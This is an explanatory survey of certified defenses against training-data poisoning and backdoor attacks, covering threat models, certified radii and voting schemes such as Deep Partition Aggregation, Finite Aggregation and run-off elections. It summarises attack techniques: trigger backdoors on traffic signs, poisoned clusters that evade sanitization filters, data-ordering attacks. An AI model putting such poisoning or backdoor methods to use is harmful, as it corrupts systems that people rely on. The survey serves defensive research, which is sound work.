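# Certified defenses against data poisoning and backdoor attacks

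## What does a certified defense against poisoning promise?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. Many models are exposed to it because they learn from material that strangers supply, such as photographs from the web, product reviews and e-mails that users have marked as spam. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observe in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker may need only a user account. A certified defense is a training procedure with a proof that, for a given input, no attacker who changes at most a stated number of training examples could have changed the model's prediction.

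The traffic-sign experiments in *BadNets* (2017) show what such an attacker can gain. The training data contained stop signs with a small yellow square on them and the label of a speed-limit sign. The resulting detector misread more than 90% of the stop signs that carried the square. The experimenters then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The square is a trigger, a pattern in the test input that sets off the planted behavior, and an attack that relies on one is a backdoor attack. In a triggerless attack, the attacker changes only the training data, and the model errs on an unaltered input. Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, uses "poisoning" only for triggerless attacks. The broader usage covers both kinds, since both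 work through the training set.

An obvious defense is to discard the training examples that look odd and train on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examined five such filters, and none of the existing attacks they tried got past them. They then designed three attacks to evade the filters. One technique was to place a few poisoned examples close together, so that a filter that discards examples far from their nearest neighbors would keep them. By adding only 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The filters had previously stopped only attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and defeating any number of known attacks doesn't rule out a better one. Hammoudeh calls defenses with only this kind of support empirical. A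 certified defense provides a guarantee that covers every attack of a given size, including those nobody has invented yet.

### The attacker's powers and their price

A certified defense makes a guarantee about every attack within a threat model, which is a precise description of what the attacker may do. Depending on the threat model, the attacker may insert new training examples, delete or modify existing ones, or flip labels, which means changing only an example's label. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also alters the test input. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add examples but not modify existing ones, because systems collect new data all the time, whereas changing stored data would first require breaking into the system. They also assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and the clean data, because a defense should not depend on secrecy.

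The poisoning budget is the largest number of examples that the attacker may insert, delete or modify, and there is more than one way to count it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the source of a widely used voting defense, measures an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples that belong to one set but not the other. For example, if the clean set consists of five photographs, a, b, c, d and e, then deleting e gives a symmetric difference of one, and so does inserting a new photograph f. Retouching c to turn it into c* gives a symmetric difference of two, because c is now only in the clean set and c* is only in the poisoned set. A modification therefore counts as a deletion plus an insertion.

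Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, reach the same weighting of insertions, deletions and modifications by a different argument. They study defenses that combine the votes of many models, each trained on its own part of the data. If every example belongs to exactly one part, an attack can affect at most r_ins + r_del + 2r_mod parts, where the three terms count insertions, deletions and modifications. Modifications count twice because a modified example may move from one part to another. A budget of nine therefore covers nine insertions, or five insertions and two modifications, or four modifications with one unit left over.

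A label flip also counts as two changes under this measure, because an example consists of an image and its label, so a new label makes a new example. If the threat model allows only label flips, it is more natural to count each flip as one. Hammoudeh mentions another measure, from Weber and colleagues, that limits the total geometric distance by which the attacker moves the training data rather than the number of examples changed. The attacker may then change every image, but only very slightly. Levine and Feizi note that on a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest guarantee of this sort amounted to a change of two pixels across the entire set. Similar numbers for two certified defenses can therefore represent quite different guarantees.

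To cover test-time changes, a guarantee needs a separate limit on them, such as a maximum trigger size. A guarantee for a photograph of a bare stop sign does not cover the same sign with a yellow square on it, and protecting against changes to both the training data and the test input requires additional methods.

### Certificates, radii and accuracy curves

Let g(T, x) be the prediction a defense makes on input x after training on the set T. A certificate for x with radius r is a proof that g(U, x) = g(T, x) for every training set U whose symmetric difference from T contains at most r examples. The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the defense provides such a proof. It is a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. If the certified radius is nine, no attack of size nine or less can change the prediction, but an attack of size ten might.

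Under the definition, the training set fully determines the prediction, but random choices during ordinary training can produce different models from the same data. Chen and colleagues therefore require reproducible training, which Levine and Feizi achieve by sorting the training examples and fixing the random seeds. Some other defenses keep the randomness and provide a certificate that holds with high probability.

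A radius applies to a single input, so researchers describe a whole defense by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least some budget r. Suppose a model classifies four of five test images correctly, with radii 12, 9, 7 and 3, and gets the fifth wrong, with radius 20. At a budget of zero, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, 80%. It falls to 60% at a budget of five and 40% at eight. The misclassified image never counts, however large its radius. The median certified radius is the largest budget at which at least half of the test inputs are both correctly classified and certified, which is 7 here.

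Levine and Feizi report a median radius of 509 on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and 9 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color photographs for training. These are about 0.85% and 0.018% of the training data. Without poisoning, the two models had accuracies of 93.4% and 70.2%. When Levine and Feizi divided the CIFAR-10 data into a thousand parts, accuracy without poisoning fell to 44.5%, and the median radius was undefined because fewer than half of the predictions were correct. A median radius is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

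Certificates also need to be in the same units before they can be compared. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's method has a median certificate of 509 units of symmetric difference, and their variant for attackers who can only flip labels has a median of 645 label flips. Each flip counts as two units of symmetric difference, because it removes one example and inserts another, so a certificate of 509 covers only 254 flips. Against this weaker attacker, the variant therefore certifies about two and a half times as much.

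A curve of certified accuracy against budget can understate the accuracy left after the worst single attack of that size. Levine and Feizi state that their attacker can use the full budget separately on each test input. Suppose two test images both have radius 8, and that overturning the first prediction takes nine mislabelled cats in the training set, while overturning the second takes nine mislabelled trucks. At a budget of nine, the usual count is zero certified predictions out of two. But an attacker with only nine examples can't overturn both, so at least one prediction will survive.

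A per-input certificate is the right guarantee against an attacker who wants one particular input misclassified, since that attacker will use the whole budget on it. An attacker who wants to ruin the model in general must settle on one poisoned training set for all inputs. For this second case, Chen and colleagues compute a collective certificate. They ask which training examples the attacker should modify, within the budget, to change as many predictions as possible at once, and write this as an optimization problem with one yes-or-no variable per training example. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method for it is known. They get a lower bound on the number of surviving predictions with less computation by splitting the test inputs into small groups, solving each group separately and adding up the damage. With one input per group, this gives the ordinary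 per-input count. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) contains a similar collective bound for Levine and Feizi's defense, with one global budget for all test inputs. Per-input curves remain valid lower bounds on what survives a single attack, but they can be more pessimistic than necessary.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate establishes that a prediction would have been the same under any poisoning within the certified radius, not that the prediction is correct. A classifier that ignores its training data and labels every input "speed limit" has an unlimited radius on every input but is useless. Certified accuracy therefore counts only predictions that are also correct, which can be checked only on test inputs with known labels. In deployment, the defense can still give a radius for a new input, but there is no known label to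 check the prediction against.

The definition above took T to be the clean training set, but the person training the model may have only a set U that an attacker may already have altered. The proof still applies, because symmetric difference is the same in both directions. If the certificate computed from U has radius nine and the clean set is within nine changes of U, then the proof covers the clean set, and a model trained on it would have given the same answer. The kind of change does reverse, however. If an attacker inserted ten examples, getting from U back to the clean set takes ten deletions, so a proof that covered only further insertions to U would not cover the clean set.

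In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) imagine a user who suspects that an attacker contributed ten training examples but does not know which ones. The user considers the full dataset and every version with ten examples removed. If training on each of them leads to the same classification of an input, the suspicion no longer matters for that input. Retraining on every version is infeasible. For a set of 1,000 examples, of which up to ten may be malicious, they estimate that there are about 10^23 possible clean sets, so a proof has to cover all of them together.

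A certificate with radius r guarantees that a prediction does not depend on changes to the training data if there were at most r of them. The user needs other evidence for that bound, such as knowing who could write to the dataset and how much they could write. A large radius does not rule out a successful attack. If an attack of size k changed a prediction, the radius computed from the poisoned data must be smaller than k, because otherwise the certificate would be false, but it can still be large. For example, an attacker who inserted 2,000 examples could cause a wrong prediction with a certified radius of several hundred, and the user would see no sign of the attack.

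### Two other guarantees that go by the name "certified"

Steinhardt and colleagues also use the term "certified defenses", but they bound a model's average loss over the whole test distribution. Levine and Feizi point out that such a bound gives no assurance about any individual input. In Steinhardt and colleagues' setup, the attacker adds a fraction ε of poisoned examples, and the defender discards outliers and then fits a model with a convex loss, for which training cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. For any candidate model, the damage is at most the average loss on the clean data plus ε times the largest loss on any single example that the filter would let through. An algorithm searches for the model that minimizes this bound. The bound on test loss is approximate, and it assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data and that the filter does not remove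 clean examples that matter. With an idealized filter that knew the true center of each class, they certified an error of at most 7% at telling handwritten ones from sevens and at most 10% at telling photographs of dogs from fish, even with 30% poison. When the filter had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error on the digits to 40%. The computation needs the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a tool for judging defenses at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. It does not cover deep neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

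*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) instead offers a guarantee that an inspector will detect a backdoored model. The inspector receives a finished classifier without its training data, and the attacker may have controlled the entire training process. CBD adds random noise to one image from each class, averages the predictions, and scores the model by how far a single class dominates. A backdoor tends to shift predictions on noisy images toward the attacker's target class. The inspector compares the score with those of "shadow" models trained on a small clean dataset, and raises an alarm if it is unusually high. Detection is guaranteed when the trigger changes the image little enough and keeps working under noise, and an inequality gives the exact trade-off. The theory assumes one trigger and one target class, and its bound on false alarms also assumes that the shadow models' scores tend to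 be higher than those of properly trained clean models. For small random triggers, the guarantee covered up to 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the harder TinyImageNet. For the more visible square used in *BadNets*, it covered at most 25% on CIFAR-10, although the detector caught 75%, and at that setting it also flagged a quarter of the clean models. Subtle triggers that differ from image to image, such as those in the WaNet attack, escape both the guarantee and the detector. Because the guarantee depends on properties of a trigger that the inspector has never seen, the absence of an alarm does not certify that a model is clean.

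## How does voting among models trained on separate data give a guarantee?

An attacker who adds one photograph to a training set can influence any model trained on the whole set. If the defender instead splits the set into fifty parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote, the photograph reaches only one model and can change only one vote. The more votes the winning class leads by, the more photographs the attacker needs to overturn it, and the defender can calculate a minimum number from the lead. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the voting defense of Levine and Feizi, certifies that the prediction will stay the same if the attacker adds fewer photographs than this minimum. The argument uses only the models' votes, so it applies to deep neural networks.

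### From votes to a radius

The defender first chooses the number of partitions, k, and a hash function h, which is a fixed rule for turning a training example into a whole number. Dividing that number by k leaves a remainder between 0 and k − 1, which determines the example's partition. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. If k is 50 and a color photograph has a pixel sum of 391,217, the remainder is 17 and the photograph goes into partition 17. Because the sums are much larger than k, the partitions are roughly equal in size.

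The defender then trains one base model on each partition. At test time, every base model classifies the input x, and DPA returns the class with the most votes. If classes tie, DPA picks the one that comes first in a fixed numbering.

Let c be the winning class, n_c its number of votes, and n_c′ the number of votes for a rival class c′. The certified radius is

r(x) = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

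where the maximum runs over all rivals c′. The term 1[c′ < c] is one if the rival has the lower number, and would therefore win a tie, and zero otherwise. The outer brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the symmetric difference between T and another training set U contains at most r(x) examples. Each of these examples belongs to one partition, so at most r(x) partitions differ between T and U. Unchanged partitions produce the same base models and therefore the same votes, so at most r(x) votes can change. Each changed vote takes at most one vote from c and gives at most one to a rival, so c's lead over any rival shrinks by at most 2r(x). By the definition of r(x), that lead was at least 2r(x), and at least 2r(x) + 1 over rivals that win ties with c. After the attack, c is still at least level with rivals that lose ties to it and at least one vote ahead of the others, so c still wins.

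Suppose that k is 50 and that 33 base models vote for "truck", 9 for "car" and 8 for other classes. The vote margin is 24. If twelve votes move from truck to car, the count is 21 to 21, so the radius is 12 if truck wins ties and 11 if car does. A radius of 12 covers twelve insertions or deletions, or six modified examples, since each modification counts twice. A radius of 11 covers five modified examples plus one insertion or deletion.

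A thirteenth poisoned example would not necessarily overturn the prediction. The proof assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different partition and that each one alone moves a vote from the winner to its strongest rival. In practice, it often takes more than one poisoned example to change a base model's vote. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. They pasted a black square into 32 training photographs and labeled those photographs as a target class. Adding the square to test photographs then made a single model predict the target class 70% of the time. Against DPA with 16 partitions, whose radius cannot exceed 8, the same attack succeeded 23% of the time. With 384 poisoned photographs, it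 succeeded more than 97% of the time against both the single model and DPA.

### What the hash and the training may depend on

The first step of the proof, that one example changes one partition, fails for many natural ways of dividing data. One such way assigns examples in file order, the first to partition 0, the second to partition 1 and so on. An attacker who inserts one example at the top shifts every later example into the next partition, which may change all fifty models. Cutting the file into fifty equal blocks has the same weakness, because the boundaries move when the total number of examples changes. Levine and Feizi therefore require a hash that depends only on the example's content.

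Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, prove a more general version of the theorem in which the hash may also use data that the defender knows to be clean. The theorem still requires that no other example the attacker could poison affects which partition a given example goes into.

A pixel sum meets this condition but is easy to manipulate, since brightening one pixel by one unit moves an image to the next partition. Wang and Feizi report that some researchers therefore assume an attacker can easily target one base model. They consider this assumption improper and propose a hash that is harder to manipulate. It multiplies each pixel value by its own random weight, adds the products, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. They use two such hashes together, so the chance that any two of the 1.28 million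 photographs share a hash value is about 10^−17. The certificate holds with either method because the proof already allows for an attacker who places each poisoned example where it does the most harm.

The second step of the proof, that an unchanged partition produces an unchanged vote, requires training to be a deterministic function of the set of examples. Neural networks normally learn from small batches of data in sequence, so the order of the examples affects the result. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who changes no examples and only rearranges the order in which the model receives them, which is enough to stop the model from learning or to plant a backdoor. Such an attack has a symmetric difference of zero, so if training depended on the order of the file, the attack could change every vote without using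 any of the budget. Levine and Feizi remove this dependence by sorting each partition by pixel values, and then by label, before training.

The guarantee can also fail if training is random. Ordinary training starts from random weights, shuffles the data, and often crops or flips the images at random. If retraining on the same data could switch three of the fifty votes in the truck example, then fifteen votes might switch when only twelve examples are poisoned, and car would win by 24 to 18 despite the radius of 12. Levine and Feizi make training repeatable by fixing the seed of the random number generator. They give each partition its own seed, because a common seed makes the base models more likely to err on the same inputs. In one MNIST experiment, separate seeds raised the accuracy of the vote from 91.6% to 93.9%, even though the average base model became slightly less accurate.

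Fixing the random seed does not remove every source of chance. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors (GPUs) do not always add in the same order. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), users can switch this effect off but cannot control it with a seed. The differences are tiny in a single operation, but they accumulate. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) fixed every other source of randomness and trained the same model repeatedly. The runs ended with identical weights on ordinary processors, but on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of inputs.

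The sorting and seeding that Levine and Feizi describe are therefore not quite enough on a GPU. The defender also has to switch on deterministic operations and keep the hardware and software fixed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that deterministic settings work within one type of GPU, but that models trained on two different types can have similar accuracy and still make very different predictions. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) says that identical seeds don't guarantee identical results across releases of the library, which Levine and Feizi used for training. The mathematics still holds if one assumes that the attacker doesn't control rounding errors and compares the actual run with an imaginary clean run in which the rounding went the same way, but nobody could repeat the training to check it.

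### More votes from weaker models

Each base model learns from only 1/k of the data, so a larger k gives the defender more votes but makes each model less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of 39,209 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The examples per model and the ceilings in the table are calculated from k by division.

| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Examples per model | Base-model accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Ceiling (k/2) |
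|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 500 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |

The margin is largest when all k models agree, and it is then k, so the certified radius cannot exceed k/2. With 50 partitions, DPA cannot certify any CIFAR-10 image against 26 insertions, however good the base models are.

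Below the ceiling, the radius is half the vote margin. The margin is the number of votes, k, multiplied by the winner's lead as a share of those votes, so raising k increases the radius only if that share falls more slowly than k grows. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions multiplied the votes by 2.5 and cut the median lead from about 75% to about 34%, so the radius rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions gave five times as many votes but cut the lead from 36% to 4%, so the radius fell. The traffic signs were the most sensitive of the three, with the lead falling from 80% to 8% when k doubled.

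On MNIST, 3,000 models that are each right only half of the time can reach 93% accuracy together because the wrong votes are split among nine other classes. If they were split evenly, the correct class would lead each rival by about 1,300 votes and the radius would be about 660, not far above the actual median of 509. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions gives a radius of about 34, but the actual median is 5. The base models there must tend to misclassify the same images, often as the same wrong class, and voting cannot correct these shared errors.

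Better base models can strengthen the guarantee without any change to the voting. The traffic-sign photographs vary widely in lighting, and a model trained on only a few examples of each sign may have no dark photographs of some signs. When Levine and Feizi evened out the brightness and contrast before training, base-model accuracy with 50 partitions rose from 73.9% to 81.0%, and the median radius rose from 20 to 23.

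The best k depends on how many poisoned examples the defender wants to withstand. A small k protects more images against a few poisoned examples, while a large k can protect the easiest images against many. The defender has to choose k before training, since each value requires a new set of models. As a rule of thumb for the largest k that preserves accuracy, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A defender can estimate that number by training a few models on small samples. If one model needs 1,000 examples and the dataset has 50,000, the rule allows about 50 partitions.

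By this measure, ImageNet has little spare data. In Wang and Feizi's tests, a single model trained on all 1.28 million photographs was 52.5% accurate, while DPA was 35.9% accurate with three partitions and 18.3% with sixteen. The base models were also narrower than the single model, but this explains little of the loss, since halving the width of a model trained on all the data lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. With sixteen partitions, the radius is at most eight photographs, less than a thousandth of a percent of the training set, and accuracy falls by almost two-thirds. On an easier task, which requires only that the right class be among 100 guesses, accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2%.

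The same difficulty arises sooner with small datasets. Gosch and colleagues tried plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a standard network dataset where the task is to sort nodes into seven classes. With 80 partitions, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on all the labels. With 281 partitions, the average model would have only four labeled nodes for seven classes, and the certificate could still cover at most 140 label flips.

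Splitting the data doesn't have to make training slower, because each model trains on less of it. Wang and Feizi's sixteen narrow models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. Classification was slower because every model has to process every input. With small batches, classifying 50,000 test photographs took 119 seconds instead of 15.

DPA's loss of accuracy may be largely unavoidable. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, DPA with the most data-efficient base models comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness.

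### Trusting the images but not the labels

In many projects, the images come from a reliable source and the labels come from strangers, so an attacker may be able to flip labels but not add, remove or alter images. Levine and Feizi designed a semi-supervised variant for this case, SS-DPA, in which every base model can learn from all the images but only from the labels in its own partition.

The defender sorts the images without looking at their labels and deals them out in that order, so that with 50 partitions every fiftieth image goes to the same one. This card-dealing scheme is safe here, although it fails against insertions, because the attacker cannot change the list of images and a relabeled image stays in the same partition. One label flip therefore changes at most one vote, and the formula for the radius is the same as before, except that the radius is measured in label flips. Gosch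 and colleagues' general theorem covers this case, with the images as the data known to be clean.

Dealing also keeps partition sizes within one example of each other, while a hash makes them only roughly equal. Equal sizes help because a model with ten fewer examples usually loses more accuracy than another gains from ten extra. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, the median radius was 645 with dealing and 606 with the hash.

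The larger gain comes from the shared images. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi first trained one network on all 50,000 images without labels, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same image. The network turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its visible features. Each base model is then a linear classifier that learns which features go with which labels. With 1,000 partitions, a base model has 50 labels to learn from. A network trained from scratch on that many labeled images was right 23.2% of the time, while a linear classifier on the shared features was right 75.8% of the time. The vote was right 89.0% of the time, and the median radius was 392 label flips, compared with 175 for an earlier defense by Rosenfeld and colleagues that averages over random label changes.

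Since the base models stay accurate with so few labels, SS-DPA can use far more partitions before accuracy drops much. On CIFAR-10, increasing k from 50 to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of the vote by less than two points and raised the median radius from 25 to 392. With 50 partitions the median was already at the ceiling, so the base models were almost unanimous on at least half of the test images. (By the formula, a unanimous vote of 50 gives a radius of 25 only to the class that wins every tie and 24 to the rest, so the reported 25 is presumably the budget at which certified accuracy drops below half.) On the traffic signs, the median rose from 25 with 50 partitions to 176 with 400, and accuracy stayed above 95%.

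Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case, in which each base model gets a single label, on the 13,007 MNIST training images of ones and sevens. They first sorted the images into two clusters by similarity, without using any labels. Each base model votes for its own label if its labeled image is in the same cluster as the test image, and for the other digit otherwise. This classifier is 95.5% accurate, and every prediction has a radius of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. The clusters already separate the two digits, so the labels are needed only to identify which digit each cluster represents.

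Counting each label flip as two changes understates what DPA proves on MNIST. The pixel-sum hash ignores the label, so a relabeled image stays in its partition and can change only one vote. DPA's median radius of 509 therefore covers 509 flips rather than 254, and SS-DPA's 645 is only about a quarter higher. On CIFAR-10 the improvement is much larger whether a flip counts as one change or two, since DPA's radius of 9 covers at most nine flips and SS-DPA's covers 392.

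SS-DPA's 392 cannot replace DPA's 9, because the two certificates cover different attacks. DPA's certificate holds if the attacker inserts nine photographs of any kind, with any labels. SS-DPA's does not cover even one inserted photograph. The shared network would learn its features partly from the new image, which could also shift later images in the sorted list into different partitions. Every base model might change, so the proof could not count any vote as unaffected. A defender who scrapes images from the web needs DPA's guarantee, however small it is, while SS-DPA's suits someone who owns the images and has paid outsiders to label them.

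For label flips, some evidence suggests that the k/2 ceiling comes more from the proof than from voting itself. The proof assumes that one flipped label could change any base model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each base model can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that could change the ensemble's prediction. It does this mainly for infinitely wide neural networks, an idealization whose training has an exact mathematical description. On CIFAR-10 with heavily regularized models, the median guarantee was 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. A model trained on only 50 labels often does change its vote after a single flip, so the extra calculation gains nothing when there are many partitions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude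 that strong guarantees do not require very large numbers of models. Their median of 219 is still well below Levine and Feizi's 392, even though they use the more lenient method of counting only correctly classified images.

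## Can a better voting scheme prove more from the same data?

DPA's proof assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into one for the runner-up. It ignores the base models that voted for other classes, even though each of them also ranks the winner against the runner-up. It also treats each test image separately, as if the attacker could poison the training set anew for each one. Several later schemes each remove one of these limitations and prove stronger guarantees from the same training set.

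### Letting each example reach several models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces a second parameter, d, alongside the number of partitions, k. A hash function divides the training set into kd small parts, and a fixed pattern assigns each part to d of the kd base models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example reaches 1/k of the models.

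Take k = 3 and d = 3. Plain partitioning gives three parts and three models. Finite Aggregation gives nine parts and nine models, which we can number from 0 to 8 and arrange in a circle. Suppose part 0 goes to models 0, 1 and 2, part 1 goes to models 1, 2 and 3, and so on around the circle, until part 8 goes to models 8, 0 and 1. Every model then trains on three of the nine parts, or a third of the data. (The actual scheme moves a randomly chosen pattern around the circle instead of using neighbors, but the counting works the same way.)

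Suppose that models 0, 3 and 6 label a test photograph dog, deer and bird, and that the other six label it cat. A poisoned example reaches three neighboring models, and any three neighbors include exactly two that vote for cat. At worst, all three switch to dog, and the count becomes 4 to 4. If cat comes first in the class numbering, it wins the tie, and the prediction survives one poisoned example. With three separate models, one poisoned example could reverse a 2 to 1 vote for cat, even though cat has the same two-thirds support.

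In general, let c be the winning class, c′ a rival, and S(j) the set of models that train on part j. Poisoning part j can reduce c's lead over c′ by at most

Δ_j = Σ_{i ∈ S(j)} (1 + 1[f_i(x) = c] − 1[f_i(x) = c′]),

where f_i(x) is the vote of model i. A model that votes for c contributes two, because c can lose a vote and c′ can gain one. A model that votes for c′ contributes nothing, and any other model contributes one. The defender adds up the r largest values of Δ_j. If the total is no larger than c's lead, or one less than the lead when c′ wins ties, then r poisoned examples cannot put c′ ahead. The certified radius is the largest r that passes this test for every rival. DPA's bound would set every Δ_j to 2d, so for a given set of models the new bound is never worse, and it is better when models that share data disagree.

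On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy at a budget of ten rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, while accuracy without poisoning stayed at about 70%. The new bound increased the radius for 38% of the test images, by 1.2 examples on average. The largest gains were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 4.77 on the traffic signs. At a budget of 20 on CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.6 points. A class must lead by about 80% of the votes to have a radius of 20 with k = 50, so most groups of models that share data already agree on the winner, which leaves little room for the new bound to improve the result.

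The price is computation. Training cost grows in proportion to d, so the CIFAR-10 result took 1,600 models instead of 50.

### A run-off between two classes

A neural network computes a score for every class, but DPA uses only the class with the highest score. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) also uses the other scores. In the first round, every base model votes for its top class, as in DPA. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. The first-round leader's margin grows if most of the models that preferred other classes score it above the runner-up.

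Suppose that 13 of 30 base models vote for truck, 9 for car, 4 for ship and 4 for plane, and that ties go to the class named first. In a plain vote, three poisoned examples can switch three votes from truck to car, which puts car ahead by 12 to 10, so the radius is 2. In a run-off between the top two classes, the models that chose ship or plane also choose between truck and car. If seven of those eight score truck above car, truck wins the run-off by 20 to 10. To change the result, the attacker must either keep truck out of the top two or make it lose the run-off.

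| Attack | Votes before | Votes after | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote: car overtakes truck | truck 13, car 9 | truck 10, car 12 | 3 |
| First round: car and ship both overtake truck | truck 13, car 9, ship 4 | truck 8, car 9, ship 9 | 5 |
| Second round: car beats truck | truck 20, car 10 | truck 14, car 16 | 6 |
| Second round: ship replaces car and beats truck | truck 23, ship 7 | truck 14, ship 16 | 9 |

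The attack in the last row starts by taking votes from car, the runner-up. Three poisoned examples are enough to put ship in the run-off instead of car, but truck then leads ship by 23 to 7, so the attacker needs nine to make ship win. Plane is no better for the attacker if truck's lead over it is just as large. The smallest successful attack on the run-off takes five poisoned examples, so the radius is 4, twice that of the plain vote.

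To find the cost of a first-round knockout, the defender considers every pair of rivals. One poisoned example can move a vote from the leader to only one of them, which cuts the lead over that rival by two and the lead over the other by one. If i and j are the reductions still needed, the smallest number of poisoned examples is

D(i, j) = 1 + min{D(i − 1, j − 2), D(i − 2, j − 1)},

until i or j is at most one, when it is half the larger number, rounded up. For the second round, the defender calculates how many examples each rival needs to reach the run-off and how many it needs to win there. The larger of these is the bound for that rival. Adding them would be unsafe, because the same poisoned models could serve both purposes. The radius is one less than the cheapest attack.

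The run-off can also shrink a radius. If only three of the eight other models preferred truck to car, truck would win by just 16 to 14 and the radius would fall to 1. Rezaei and colleagues also report slightly lower accuracy without poisoning, since models that misjudge an image now help to decide between the finalists. Overall, certified accuracy usually rises, as their results for CIFAR-10 with k = 50 show:

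| Method | Models trained | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| DPA with 32 models per partition | 1,600 | 65.8% | 60.9% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
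| The same with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The run-off needs no extra training, and at large budgets DPA with a run-off beats Finite Aggregation without one. With k = 250, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train the models for DPA and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. At a budget of 40, DPA with a run-off certified 23.2% of the test images, and Finite Aggregation certified 22.0%.

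The last two rows of the table use an anonymous reviewer's idea of training 32 models on each partition with different random seeds and averaging their scores before the vote. At a budget of 20, this method with a run-off beats Finite Aggregation by 27.7 percentage points, but the run-off contributes less than one point of that. The size of the gain from averaging is puzzling, because going from 16 to 32 models per partition raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, from 26.0%. The same step at the same budget added less than one point on the traffic signs with k = 50. Until somebody repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment, the gains of two to six points in the other rows are a safer guide to what a better voting scheme can add.

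### One attack against many inputs

The collective certificate of Chen and colleagues assumes that the attacker must use the same poisoned training set against all test inputs. It works best when each training example can influence only a few base models. Ordinary bagging does not ensure this, because it trains each base model on a random sample of the data, and some examples appear in many samples.

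Chen and colleagues replace the random draw with hash bagging. The defender chooses the sample size K and the number of models G. One hash function divides the N training examples into about N/K parts, one per model. If G is larger than that, another hash function divides the whole dataset again. An inserted example affects at most one model per hash function. When one hash function is enough, the scheme is the same as DPA. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, each trained on a fiftieth of the data, ordinary bagging certified none of 10,000 predictions at a poisoning budget of five, while hash bagging certified 7,268.

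Overlap between training sets does not help by itself. On a dataset of bank customers, 40 models from two hash functions did about as well as 20 models from one, because each inserted example could change two votes out of 40 instead of one out of 20. Finite Aggregation gains from overlap because its bound depends on which models share an example and how those models vote.

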